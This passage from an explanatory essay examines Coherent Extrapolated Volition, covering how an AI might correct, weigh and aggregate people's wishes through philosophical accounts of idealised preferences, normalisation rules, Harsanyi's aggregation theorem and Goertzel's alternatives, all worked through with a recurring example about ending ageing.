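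People with gaps in their preferences can also be money-pumped, but the argument is weaker than the one with fruit. Suppose you have the egg and the dollar. You have no preference between these and the album, so you might swap them for the album. You also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so you might then swap the album for the egg. You now have the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what you had at first.

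The critic pointed out that your preferences do not force you to make both swaps. You could refuse anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. This rule never requires you to act against your definite preferences, as long as they contain no cycles and you know which trades are coming. The person with the fruit, by contrast, wanted every trade.

A defender of completeness could reply that your choices would then depend on what you had turned down earlier as well as on the options in front of you. That seems a minor drawback, and many people who had to choose between a family album and a fortune would probably find it natural. Cycles and gaps therefore deserve different treatment, because a cycle sometimes needs repair, whereas an AI that fills a gap is making up a preference the person does not have.

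Of the 100 people, some of the 30 described as indifferent to ending ageing might instead have a gap in their preferences. The AI could test this by asking whether a small extra benefit, offered with either outcome, would make them prefer that outcome. If it treated gaps as errors and filled them in as it thought best, it could add up to 30 votes to either side. That could decide the result, because the supporters were only 15 ahead after repair.

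### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers considered how to correct people's wishes long before anyone proposed that an AI should do it. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Theories of this kind are called full-information accounts. Loeb (1995) traces them to the intuitions that what is good for you must connect with what could motivate you, and that your motives improve when you understand the facts.

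In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a method for correcting desires called cognitive psychotherapy. You confront a desire with the relevant information by picturing that information repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it survives. Brandt wanted the method to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells you what you ought to want. This makes the meaning of "all available relevant information" important, and Velleman (1988) notes that Brandt gives the phrase its own definition.

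Critics have asked whether surviving Brandt's method makes a desire rational or only shows that it already was. If surviving makes it rational, then a hatred that no fact can shift is rational because it is stubborn. If surviving only shows that the desire was already rational, its rationality depends on some other standard, which Brandt's method does not supply. The same question arises for a filter in CEV.

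The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguished "manifest" preferences from "true" ones. Manifest preferences show in your behaviour, and they may come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those you would have if you knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest care, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". He thought society should go by true preferences.

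He also defended preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good for them. On this view, when we say that someone wants something bad for them, we must mean that it conflicts with their deeper preferences. This is very like Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred. However, a designer would still have to decide much about what counts as the state of mind Harsanyi describes. Somebody who has just lost a parent may be unable to reason calmly about ageing, or may understand better than anyone what is at stake.

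### Can a better-informed self speak for you?

Full-information accounts have problems even in simple cases. If you want to see a film, you have good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would already know and would not bother. So some philosophers ask what your ideal self would want you to do in your actual position. Rosati (1995) named these "Ideal Advisor" views. An adviser who knew what it would be like to live each of your possible lives could supposedly tell you which was best, even if you couldn't compare them yourself.

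Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections and ask whether they also apply to "personal CEV", the extrapolated volition of one person.

Sobel first objects that you have too many ideal selves. An idealised version of you at 20 might disagree with an idealised version of you at 60. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way of trading off what each one wants.

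Sobel also objects that you can judge some lives only by living them, but living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible solution he can find is for the adviser to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser might still be unable to judge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Requiring the adviser to stay sane may not help, because perhaps nobody sufficiently like you could go through the process and stay sane.

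Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who had known near-perfection might decide that you would be better off dead. We might judge our own lives similarly after an accident that caused severe brain damage. One reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article suggested that this judgment comes from people's bias toward feeling losses about twice as keenly as equal gains. The reader argued that an AI would have to correct this bias anyway, because the bias already produces circular preferences.

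Sobel raises a more general worry in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes. He holds that when we imagine a fully informed self, we remove limitations that help to shape our capacity to value things in the first place.

Rosati questions why you should accept the authority of a fully informed stranger who developed from you. She holds that what is good for you has to connect with what you care about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. She adds that full-information accounts identify you with your current motives, although you may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that your ideals are among your motives. CEV is less exposed to this objection than the theories Rosati attacked, because it explicitly takes into account what kind of person you wish you were.

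Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that your fully informed self could not reasonably want you to have a desire unless you had some rational way of acquiring it. Its recommendations are therefore limited to what it could reliably explain to you. Yudkowsky's concept of distance measures much the same thing, but he treats it as a reason for caution rather than an absolute limit.

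Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that these philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person, so their theories need to give plausible answers in every case. Personal CEV is only a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what someone values. They suggest a method based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament for competing moral theories. The AI simulates many versions of you, starting from different moments in your life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

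The parliament gives the AI a way to combine the many voices without anyone having to live through several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it does little about an adviser who thinks you would be better off dead. No member has experienced every life, so members may misjudge what they are missing. If most of your possible lives would drive you insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament that is mostly insane. The simulations might also be detailed enough to count as people, with moral claims of their own.

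Their reply is sound but incomplete, since an imperfect method of finding things out can still be useful. The philosopher David Enoch used watches to make a related point. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and we would have no reason to check. Similarly, an AI has a reason to correct its model of Fred if there is some fact about what Fred wants that the model could get wrong.

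But it is less clear what that fact is when the extrapolation goes far beyond the present Fred. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means, as well as a target for an AI, which goes further than Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest. Anyone who accepts that theory still has to answer Sobel. Someone specifying CEV can set the theory aside, but must decide who sits in the parliament, and that choice can change a person's extrapolated wish as much as any filter.

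### The consistent fanatic

Correcting errors doesn't change a wish that contains none. Imagine a man who wants the members of another religion to suffer. He has no false beliefs about them, he reasons well, and he isn't muddled. Unlike Fred, he doesn't want to become someone who hates less, and he would want the AI to include his hatred. Correction would leave his wish unchanged, and under the 2004 definition the wish would even carry more weight than a kinder person's muddled goodwill.

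Removing contradictions can make a person worse. Someone torn between cruelty and guilt could become consistent by giving up either one, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

Harsanyi thought that correcting people's preferences would not be enough. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they were a person's true preferences. He reasoned that our moral duties to other people are based on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. He still counted someone with such preferences as a member of the moral community, but excluded the hostile part of their personality. He admitted that he had no full theory of which interests are legitimate, and hoped that somebody would produce one.

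Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, describes the same difficulty for utilitarianism. If we consider only the satisfaction people get, we can't tell the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. A utilitarian might want a rule that filters out sadistic preferences before counting the rest. Such a rule is very different from telling Fred where the diamond is, because it does not rely on anything the person would accept.

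Yudkowsky doesn't want programmers to write in a rule of this kind. He considers the suggestion that the AI extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He replies that the judgement that compassion is better came from a human mind, so the AI will find it there when it extrapolates people's wish to be better. The argument is persuasive about people who have that wish. Yudkowsky thinks most people do, but calls his own intuitive evidence "worthless reasoning". The argument doesn't help with the fanatic, who doesn't have the wish. Any protection from him has to come from other people's opposition, or from a separate rule about people who disregard others.

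### Who decides what is wiser?

The defender of CEV who proposed simulating conversations about death also claimed that the AI would only work out what a wiser version of each person would say, without imposing its own judgement. The defender's method was to send someone who did not mind dying to the web forum LessWrong, teach them techniques of rationality until they reasoned well enough, and then ask them again.

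Another reader replied that somebody else would send the same person to church. The AI has to know which of these makes people wiser, which requires some judgement. The defender conceded the point but could not imagine that anyone who fully understood both rationality and the church's teachings would send people to church. The defender added that the AI could perhaps let the person try both.

The defender may be right about what such a person would think, but designers who assume this have decided the question before extrapolating anyone. The defender also remarked that only transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits such as ageing, seem to realise that refusing to prevent death makes no sense. An AI built on that view would treat the 20 people with a settled conviction about ageing as if they had not finished learning.

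Yudkowsky had already answered a similar question in the 2004 essay. He asks how the procedure could know what is wiser, except by looking at the person's own idea of wisdom. The extrapolation starts from your present self and asks which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, since asking which you would choose if you were wiser would be circular. This gives a somewhat wiser version of you, who can choose the next definition, and so on, while the AI keeps track of the growing distance from your present self.

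This is a good answer to the objection that programmers must define wisdom. It also rules out searching for people who meet the programmers' own criteria and giving them extra influence, which Yudkowsky calls "taking over the world by proxy".

The starting point still matters. Ana, who could become a nun or an atheist depending on which arguments she heard first, might give more weight to tradition each time she revised her idea of wisdom, or more weight to doubt. Both final selves could approve of every step that led to them. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different final results, and that programmers influence the result even when they leave the decision to humanity. The AI can try more than one route and treat any difference between the results as spread. This protects people from the designers' preferred route, but probably leaves fewer questions with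 a definite answer.

### Signs of a bad filter

A designer can check for several warning signs before applying a filter to anyone's wishes. The clearest is that the filter mostly removes wishes the designer disagrees with. In the population of 100, the AI found something wrong with 40 of the 60 opponents and none of the ten supporters. That could be accurate, but we would also expect it if the designer wanted to end ageing and examined only the people who disagreed. The designer should look equally hard for false beliefs among the supporters, and have someone who hopes people will go on ageing check the results.

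It is also a bad sign if the AI can explain removing a wish only by referring to the conclusion, as in "Nobody sensible wants to grow old." The AI should be able to identify the mistaken belief or inference, as in "You think you would be bedridden, and you wouldn't be." It should also be able to predict what the person would want after the mistake was corrected, and estimate how much teaching they would need before they agreed.

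A designer can also influence the result by choosing how far to extrapolate. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the al-Qaeda programmers worry that only a quarter of the world is Islamic. They ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to get past what the programmers see as muddled opposition and accept Islam. A designer who keeps extrapolating until everyone wants to live forever is doing the same thing, and just as sincerely. Designers should fix the distance before anyone knows where people end up, and for reasons unrelated to ageing.

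The same goes for trying one version of the procedure after another. Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering to search through reasonable-seeming definitions for one that especially suits you. If the first version fails, he would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts, and he expects them to rethink their whole strategy before trying again. By his reckoning, choosing among three versions gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among 16 would give them four bits.

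A filter that passes these tests will usually leave some disagreement. In the population of 100, 35 people now want to end ageing and 20 do not. Both groups have their facts right and know what they want, so the AI has nothing left to correct in either.

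## Measuring agreement between people

After an AI has corrected everyone it can, it still has to compare people who want different things. In Yudkowsky's example, if 60% of humanity mildly wanted something and their wish was muddled, the 10% who felt strongly and clearly the other way might be enough to counter them. Suppose 60% of people would mildly like to move a festival to the nearest weekend, though they would grumble about the new date too, while 10% regard the present date as sacred. The AI would then keep the present date. The smaller group can block the change, but it can't necessarily make the AI do what it wants.

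The essay has no formula for this, so here is one purely as an illustration. Give each person's wish a strength, and a clarity between 0 (hopelessly muddled or unpredictable) and 1 (perfectly clear). Then multiply the two and add up the results:

score of a side = sum of (strength × clarity) for everyone on that side

If the 60 have strength 1 and clarity 0.2, they score 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12. If the ten have strength 5 and clarity 1, they score 10 × 5 × 1 = 50. Much of this gap comes from clarity. At these clarity levels, the ten would match the 60 by caring only 1.2 times as much, but they would have to care six times as much if the 60 were perfectly clear.

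In the population of 100, support for ending ageing led by 35 heads to 20 after the AI had repaired people's false beliefs and left out the 15 muddled opponents. Suppose their strengths and clarities are as follows:

| Group | People | Strength | Clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original supporters | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Supporters who changed their minds | 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Settled opponents | 20 | 4 | 1 | 80 |
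| Muddled opponents | 15 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |

Support now scores 75 and opposition 83, so ageing continues. The 25 people who changed sides care much less about the question than the 20 with a settled conviction. Someone has to supply every figure in the table, including the number of people.

### Whose wishes count

On Arbital, Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate every living human and give each the same weight. He calls the beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates the "extrapolation base", and gives three reasons not to add all other mammals to it. First, if mammals matter, extrapolated humans will discover this and protect them anyway, but if they don't, an AI that counted them from the start might be unable to correct the mistake. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, and could outvote humanity and choose to rule over other, suffering animals. Third, people who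 care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, which seems fair to everyone who does not care.

He notices that the people who build the AI could use the first two reasons to leave out the rest of humanity. They could say that counting strangers may be a mistake, and that if it isn't, their own volitions will include them. So he relies mostly on a political argument. Living people can sponsor the project, tolerate it or get angry about it, and other mammals can't. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The dead can't complain either, but the AI could later add someone like the physicist Leo Szilard if most people's volitions favored including him.

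Young children and uncontacted tribes can't protest their exclusion any more than animals can, so Yudkowsky includes them for other reasons. It seems nastier to ignore powerless people who are alive than those who are dead. These children and tribes will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence if it left them out. But animals will live in that future too, and people may be just as offended if the AI left out a dead parent. Drawing the line at living humans is reasonable, but other choices would also be fair.

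If a child is counted, it is also unclear which version of the child to count. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky points out that the plan for a six-month-old to become an adult human comes from genes and parents, not from the infant's mind. So an AI that extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind might produce a very powerful infant.

A commenter on the Arbital page invented five people with rival proposals. Alice would give equal weight to everyone now living, and Bob to every creature the AI can plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. The commenter did not think any of these was a strong Schelling point. If the purpose is to prevent a fight over AI, it might make more sense to give each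 person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly all researchers, investors and regulators, the people best placed to wreck the agreement.

This is a serious objection to defending equal weights as a way to keep the peace. It doesn't refute the argument that equal weights are fair, but fair weights can differ from the weights that would keep the peace. If the ten original supporters were powerful enough for Carol's rule to triple their weight, support for ending ageing would rise from 75 to 175, and the 20 settled opponents would have good reason to feel cheated.

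### A trillion copies of one man

Equal weights also require a rule for what counts as a separate person. In Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, set in 2045, Dr Evil is losing a race to build AI, and his rivals will start running CEV in a week. He can't build an AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as a program, which the rivals' AI will presumably count as human. If there were eight billion other people, a trillion copies of him would leave them with about 0.8% of the weight.

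He has enough storage for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but nearly identical files compress very well. He gives each copy a small experience of its own, in case the AI doesn't count exact duplicates, and packs all trillion copies into one archive.

Readers suggested several defences. The AI could use the population on some earlier date, such as the year 2000, but one reader asked why groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 should keep their advantage. The same question applies to any other date. Another reader proposed ignoring deliberate changes in population. A critic replied that the AI would then have to add a few million Carthaginians, since Rome wiped out their ancestors.

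The AI might instead extrapolate every possible human, so that nobody could gain influence by copying themselves. But then it would need to define which possible minds count as human. If the designers choose a typical human and include every mind sufficiently similar, they can steer the result through that choice. If they average all existing people to find the typical human, Dr Evil can shift the average by making copies of himself.

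A further example from the discussion shows why punishing cheats would not easily solve this. A scientist who has never heard of CEV makes trillions of copies of himself, each to examine a different hypothesis, and plans to merge or discard them when he has an answer. The AI happens to start counting before he finishes.

A group of nearly identical minds could share one vote. That would stop both Dr Evil and the scientist, but a monastery might also lose most of its votes if the monks had come to think alike after decades together. The AI would need to distinguish copying a mind from persuading one. Otherwise, a single settled opponent in the population of 100 could make nine copies of herself and raise the opposition's score from 83 to 119.

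### How strong is a wish?

Even if everyone agreed on whom to count, a small change in the strengths the AI assigns could reverse the result for ageing. If it gave each of the ten original supporters a strength of 6 instead of 5, support would win by 85 to 83. Nobody would have changed their mind and no fact about ageing would be different, so the AI would need some reason to choose 6 over 5.

Gambles can justify the numbers an AI assigns to one person's wishes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond, but wants an end to ageing much more. If he is indifferent between getting a diamond for sure and a 20% chance of ending ageing, then the diamond is worth 0.2 on a scale where getting nothing is 0 and ending ageing is 1. The AI can place Fred's other wishes on the same scale.

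It can do the same for Steve, but nothing connects the two scales. They are like Celsius and Fahrenheit with no way to convert between them. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, people's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as great as Bob's for beer over vodka. People still make such comparisons all the time. Narens and Skyrms consider whether Adam should do the washing so that Eve doesn't have to. Adam and Eve know each other's preferences perfectly, but this doesn't help, because there is no further fact about how their units compare.

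Yudkowsky suggests that a wish should count for more if it comes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. An AI that could read brains might compare emotions directly, but then excitable people would have more say than calm ones about everything. Counting settled philosophy as well would give more weight to people whose convictions are firm but quiet. Nobody has proposed how to weigh the two against each other, and comparing the wishes of the 100 people could easily require it, if the supporters were frightened of growing old and the opponents had thought about it calmly for years.

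How well somebody's preferences are satisfied is also different from how well off they are. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, took utility to be only a position in a person's ranking of outcomes. Two people could then both be halfway up their rankings while one was miserable and the other content. Comparing people's preferences this way doesn't automatically lead to extra help for the miserable one.

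### Putting everyone on the same scale

The simplest convention, called the zero-one rule or equal range, gives each person's best possible outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a 0. It looks fair, but the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that other rules have a similar symmetry. For example, another rule could give the worst outcome a 0 and make the utilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. Someone who liked many outcomes would then assign less utility to each.

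Equal range also scales a person's wishes using only their two most extreme outcomes. Suppose two people have identical everyday wishes, except that one also badly wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be odd. If that wish is worth 90 units to them and all their everyday wishes together are worth ten, their everyday wishes take up only a tenth of their scale. The other person's everyday wishes fill the whole scale and so count ten times as much, even though the AI cannot change the number of stars.

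*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively prefers equal variance. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average, and the AI would equalise it by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The paper is mostly about comparing moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people. It considers two precise definitions of what it means for everyone to have an "equal say". Under reasonable assumptions, equal variance follows from both definitions, but equal range follows only from the first.

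Suppose there are ten possible futures. Ana likes one of them, Fred likes five, and neither cares about anything else. If their preferences are scaled to have equal range, a future they like is worth 1 to each of them and any other future is worth 0. If their preferences are scaled to have a variance of 1, the gap between a future they like and one they don't is about 3.3 for Ana and 2 for Fred. Ana's gap is larger because her influence is concentrated on one wish.

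This seems sensible, but the result depends on how the AI lists the futures. If somebody splits Ana's favourite into five versions that differ only in the colour of the curtains, she likes five futures out of 14, and the gap falls to about 2.1. The paper proposes weighting the possible choices by how likely they were to come up, judged before seeing any evidence. That may stop the curtains from affecting the result, but someone then has to choose the probabilities.

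Both rules give odd results for people who hardly care about anything. A completely indifferent person gets no say, because there is nothing to scale up, but someone who cares very slightly about a single thing gets a full say about it. If the 100 people cared only about ageing, equal range would discard most of the AI's information about how strongly people cared. It would give every supporter and opponent a strength of 1, and support would win by 35 to 23.

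Rescaling people's wishes separately for each decision would stop distant stars from affecting today's vote, but the paper proves that every rule of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under equal range, for example, when there are only two options, each person's favourite gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose three friends are ordering a pizza. One ranks the toppings onion, pineapple, mushroom. Another ranks them pineapple, mushroom, onion, and the last ranks them mushroom, onion, pineapple. By two votes to one, they prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The AI therefore has the same problem as with one person's pizza cycle, even though each friend's ranking is consistent.

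So the AI should set each person's scale once, over everything it might have to decide. Even then, no scale is neutral. Equal variance is a good way to give everyone an equal say, but a poor measure of who cares more.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, who wanted to exclude malicious preferences, also proved the best-known result about adding people's wishes together. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, trace this result to his article of 1955 and a chapter of his 1977 book. It rests on three assumptions:

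- Each person's preferences over gambles fit expected utility theory.
- The preferences of whoever chooses for the group, here the AI, also fit expected utility theory.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the AI.

The theory requires, among other things, what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls independence. If one prospect is better than another, it stays better when you mix the same chance of a third prospect into both.

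From these assumptions, Harsanyi showed that the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Each U is one person's utility, each a is a fixed weight, and there may be a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Under the third assumption, two prospects that give everyone the same utilities must be equally good, so the AI's valuation can depend only on people's utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the outcomes, and the AI's valuation of the toss must likewise be the average of its valuations of the outcomes. The only formulas that always preserve averages are weighted sums, with or without a constant.

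*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to a Friendly AI. It assumes that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, which is harder to reject than Harsanyi's assumption that the AI is indifferent whenever everyone is. It also assumes that, for at least one pair of options, C and D, everyone prefers C to D. Together these imply Harsanyi's assumption. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and mix a tiny chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B. Everyone now prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too, however small the chance. The AI therefore can't have preferred B to begin with. Swapping A and B shows that it can't have preferred A either, so it must be indifferent.

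The post concludes that people who want to add a bonus for equality should accept plain addition instead, because the bonus could lead the AI to do something that nobody wants. Suppose Fred and Steve have one dose of a drug to share. Either of them would gain 1 from the whole dose, but each would gain only 0.4 from half. Both would rather toss a coin for it, which is worth 0.5 to each on average. An AI that judged every outcome by the person who gained least would value both results of the toss at 0 and the split at 0.4, so it would split the dose against both men's wishes.

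This is a strong argument against that way of caring about equality. One reader replied that nobody has to like a theorem's conclusion, but that people who dislike it should say which assumption they reject. There are several assumptions they could reject.

The post assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the population can change, people have an incentive to create, destroy or modify one another, as Dr Evil does. The theorem can't help the AI decide which copies to include.

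Readers also objected that humans don't fit expected utility theory. One reply was that extrapolation would presumably give people rational preferences before the AI added them up. This may be too hopeful, because the 2004 definition allows for people who are still muddled or unpredictable after extrapolation. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, offer a partial solution. They allow both the people and the group to have no preference between some options, and they get a set of weighted sums instead of one. The group then prefers A to B only when every sum in the set ranks A above B. If the AI could not tell whether the ten original supporters had a strength of 5 or 6, it could keep a sum for each. One sum favours ending ageing and the other doesn't, so the AI would have no preference.

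A different objection is that a weighted sum can be unfair. In an example from the discussion of the post, one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% of it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. A fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so both prefer the toss. But a weighted sum can never rank the toss above both of its possible results, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged. An AI that used a weighted sum might make paperclips, and the agent that wanted staples would have been better off fighting. Another participant suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI to serve the winner. The critic agreed that this would technically work, but said that such an AI wouldn't embody what the two agents want jointly.

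Sen doubted that the theorem had much to do with ethics. He called it a representation theorem, since the utilities represent people's choices between gambles and their sum need not measure anything good. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a partial defence in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a separate utilitarian ranking, which orders outcomes without risk by the sum of people's utilities, and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum.

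Harsanyi's assumptions don't determine how much weight each person gets. An AI that gave Fred a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0 would pass every test in the LessWrong post, since whenever everyone prefers A, Fred does too. Equal weights have no meaning until the AI has chosen a scale for comparing people's utilities, because doubling the numbers on Fred's scale has the same effect as doubling his weight. One participant worried about a "utility monster", someone who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so takes them all. The AI could give the monster a small weight, as the reply pointed out, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

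### What clarity does to the sum

A single number for clarity would not distinguish muddle from spread. Muddled wishes should probably count for less, because if you would be annoyed either way, it doesn't matter much which outcome you get. With spread, the outcome may matter to you enormously once you know what you want. If someone has a 60% chance of coming to support a plan and a 40% chance of coming to oppose it, the AI could divide their wish between the two sides in that proportion.

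The clarity number can also decide the result. With the original supporters at strength 6, support led by 85 to 83. If the AI raised the clarity of the 15 muddled opponents from 0.2 to 0.4, opposition would win by 86 to 85.

Weights that change from one issue to another can cause a worse problem. In an example from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather cure breast cancer. Suppose we count Alice's opinion double on breast cancer and Bob's double on prostate cancer, because each is more likely to get that disease. The cure for prostate cancer then gets 10 + 200 = 210 and the cure for breast cancer gets 30 + 150 = 180, so we pick the cure they both like less.

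Clarity is a weight of this kind. If Alice had a clarity of 1 about breast cancer and 0.5 about prostate cancer, and Bob the reverse, the illustrative score would give 105 to prostate cancer and 90 to breast cancer. To avoid this, the AI could ask each person directly which cure they would choose. Alice and Bob would then choose the same cure, and no clarity above zero could reverse the result. But an AI that compared every pair of options this way could still end up with a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

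Yudkowsky also wants muddle, spread and distance to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". His example is a far-off future self with an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. In the illustrative score, the AI could do this by squaring supporters' clarity but not opponents'. The 60 people with a muddled wish would then score 2.4 if they wanted something done and 12 if they wanted something stopped.

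### Support minus opposition

A specification should record both sides' scores as well as the difference between them, because the difference alone doesn't show how much opposition there is. A score of 1,008 to 1,000 gives the same lead as a score of eight to zero, even though people are bitterly divided in the first case and almost nobody objects in the second. The 2004 definition requires strong agreement without strong disagreement, so it has to distinguish these cases.

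Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. A designer could achieve this by multiplying the opposition's score by a number above 1 before subtracting it. With a multiplier of 1.25, opposition to ending ageing would rise from 83 to about 104, and the ten original supporters would need a strength of nearly 8 to win, up from slightly more than 5.

Which side counts as the opposition depends on the current situation. If ageing had ended long ago and the same people were deciding whether to bring it back, the 20 settled opponents of ending ageing would now want the change, and the AI would multiply the score of those who wanted ageing to stay ended. With scores of 85 and 83, the AI would keep whichever situation already existed, whether or not people aged.

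That goes against Harsanyi's theorem, since a weighted sum gives the same ranking wherever you start. It may still be a good idea, because people can be wrong about their wishes, an AI can be wrong about people, and some changes can't be reversed. But the rule also protects whatever already exists, including things that nobody would choose. How large a lead the AI should require is a separate decision.

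### Goertzel's single objective

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought the extrapolation in CEV was a mistake and proposed an alternative that tries to find coherence and agreement at the same time. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrites the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI discovers that Susie reminds Fred of his mother and that Fred hopes to become a being who feels no lust, so it concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel expected most people to be extremely wary of an AI that treated them like this, and he preferred to start with what people choose now.

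He treats each person's goals and beliefs as a single set, which he calls a "gobs", because we often can't interpret a goal without knowing what the person believes. A gobs need not be consistent. The AI then looks for one new gobs for the whole population that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so that a short description can capture it.
- It is similar, on average, to the gobses that people actually have.
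- The evidence supports its beliefs.

Consistency and evidence partly filter wishes, as the filtering reading requires, while similarity measures agreement between people. But the AI filters only the final set, not each person's wishes, and this can change the outcome.

Before the AI corrected anyone, 60 of the 100 people opposed ending ageing, including 25 who wrongly believed they would spend centuries in bed. Goertzel's AI could choose a gobs that opposes ending ageing but includes the true belief that people would stay healthy, because the belief has good evidence, the goal is close to what most people want, and the two are consistent. The AI would then correct the mistake but keep the goal that 25 people had adopted because of it. Correcting each person first would have moved those 25 to the other side.

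Goertzel might not mind if the AI's summary of people's views included their illusions. He thought that growing past one's own illusions was part of being human, and that an AI shouldn't do it on people's behalf. He wanted the summary to evolve along with humanity, and accepted that it would probably contain more of humanity's bad aspects than CEV would. He also suggested ignoring the views people have in a rage, and teaching people to reflect before the AI summarises their views.

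His criteria can conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Suppose 70% of people hold a false belief. Keeping it scores 0.7 for similarity and 0 for evidence, while dropping it scores 0.3 for similarity and 1 for evidence. If similarity has a weight of 1, the AI drops the belief only when evidence has a weight above 0.4.

Even "on average" can be measured in more than one way. Suppose two people are at 0 on a line and a third is at 9. If the AI minimizes the total distance to them, it chooses 0 and ignores the third person. If it minimizes the sum of the squared distances, it chooses 3, and if it minimizes the distance to whoever is furthest away, it chooses 4.5. A commenter, Ed Porter, also wanted the AI to consider how important each goal is to people, because he thought a minority's strong wish should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one. Goertzel's four criteria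 don't explicitly include the strength of wishes, so a designer who agreed with Porter would have to add it and find a common scale for comparing it between people.

Goertzel listed most of these choices himself and considered them a strength. He suspected that CEV would involve just as many if anyone specified it precisely, and that some weight in it would determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. Trying to write even a crude score for the 100 people suggests he was right. An advantage of his proposal is that researchers could try it on simple software agents, whose goals and beliefs they can write out in logic, and see how much each choice changes the result.

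He also had a practical reason to look for the whole set at once. When he used a reasoning system to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original beliefs, even though there was a consistent set close to them. An AI that corrected Fred step by step could drift in the same way.

In 2012, Goertzel proposed "Coherent Blended Volition", partly because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean "averaged". A blend combines important parts of different views into something new, and everyone involved has to agree that it captures enough of the essence of their own view. He took the idea from work on creativity. He also pointed to South Africa, where people with deeply opposed views had explored possible futures together in detail as apartheid was ending. People would do the blending themselves, using better online discussion tools, instead of leaving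 it to an AI's calculations.

This avoids comparing Fred's units with Steve's, because each person judges whether the blend is good enough for them. The 100 people might agree to let everyone decide for themselves whether to age. But some of the 20 settled opponents think each generation should make way for the next, and a world in which their neighbours never die may not reflect enough of that view for them. If even one of them refuses, there is no blend, unless the others decide they can go ahead without everyone's consent.

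## Deciding how much agreement to require

After an AI has compared people's wishes, it still needs a rule for how much agreement is enough to act on. A simple majority is the obvious minimum, and it works well when there are two options. With three or more, majority votes can contradict each other even if each person's preferences are consistent, as happened when the three friends voted on pizza toppings.

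Suppose the 100 people have to choose between three policies on ageing:

- A: the AI ends ageing for everyone.
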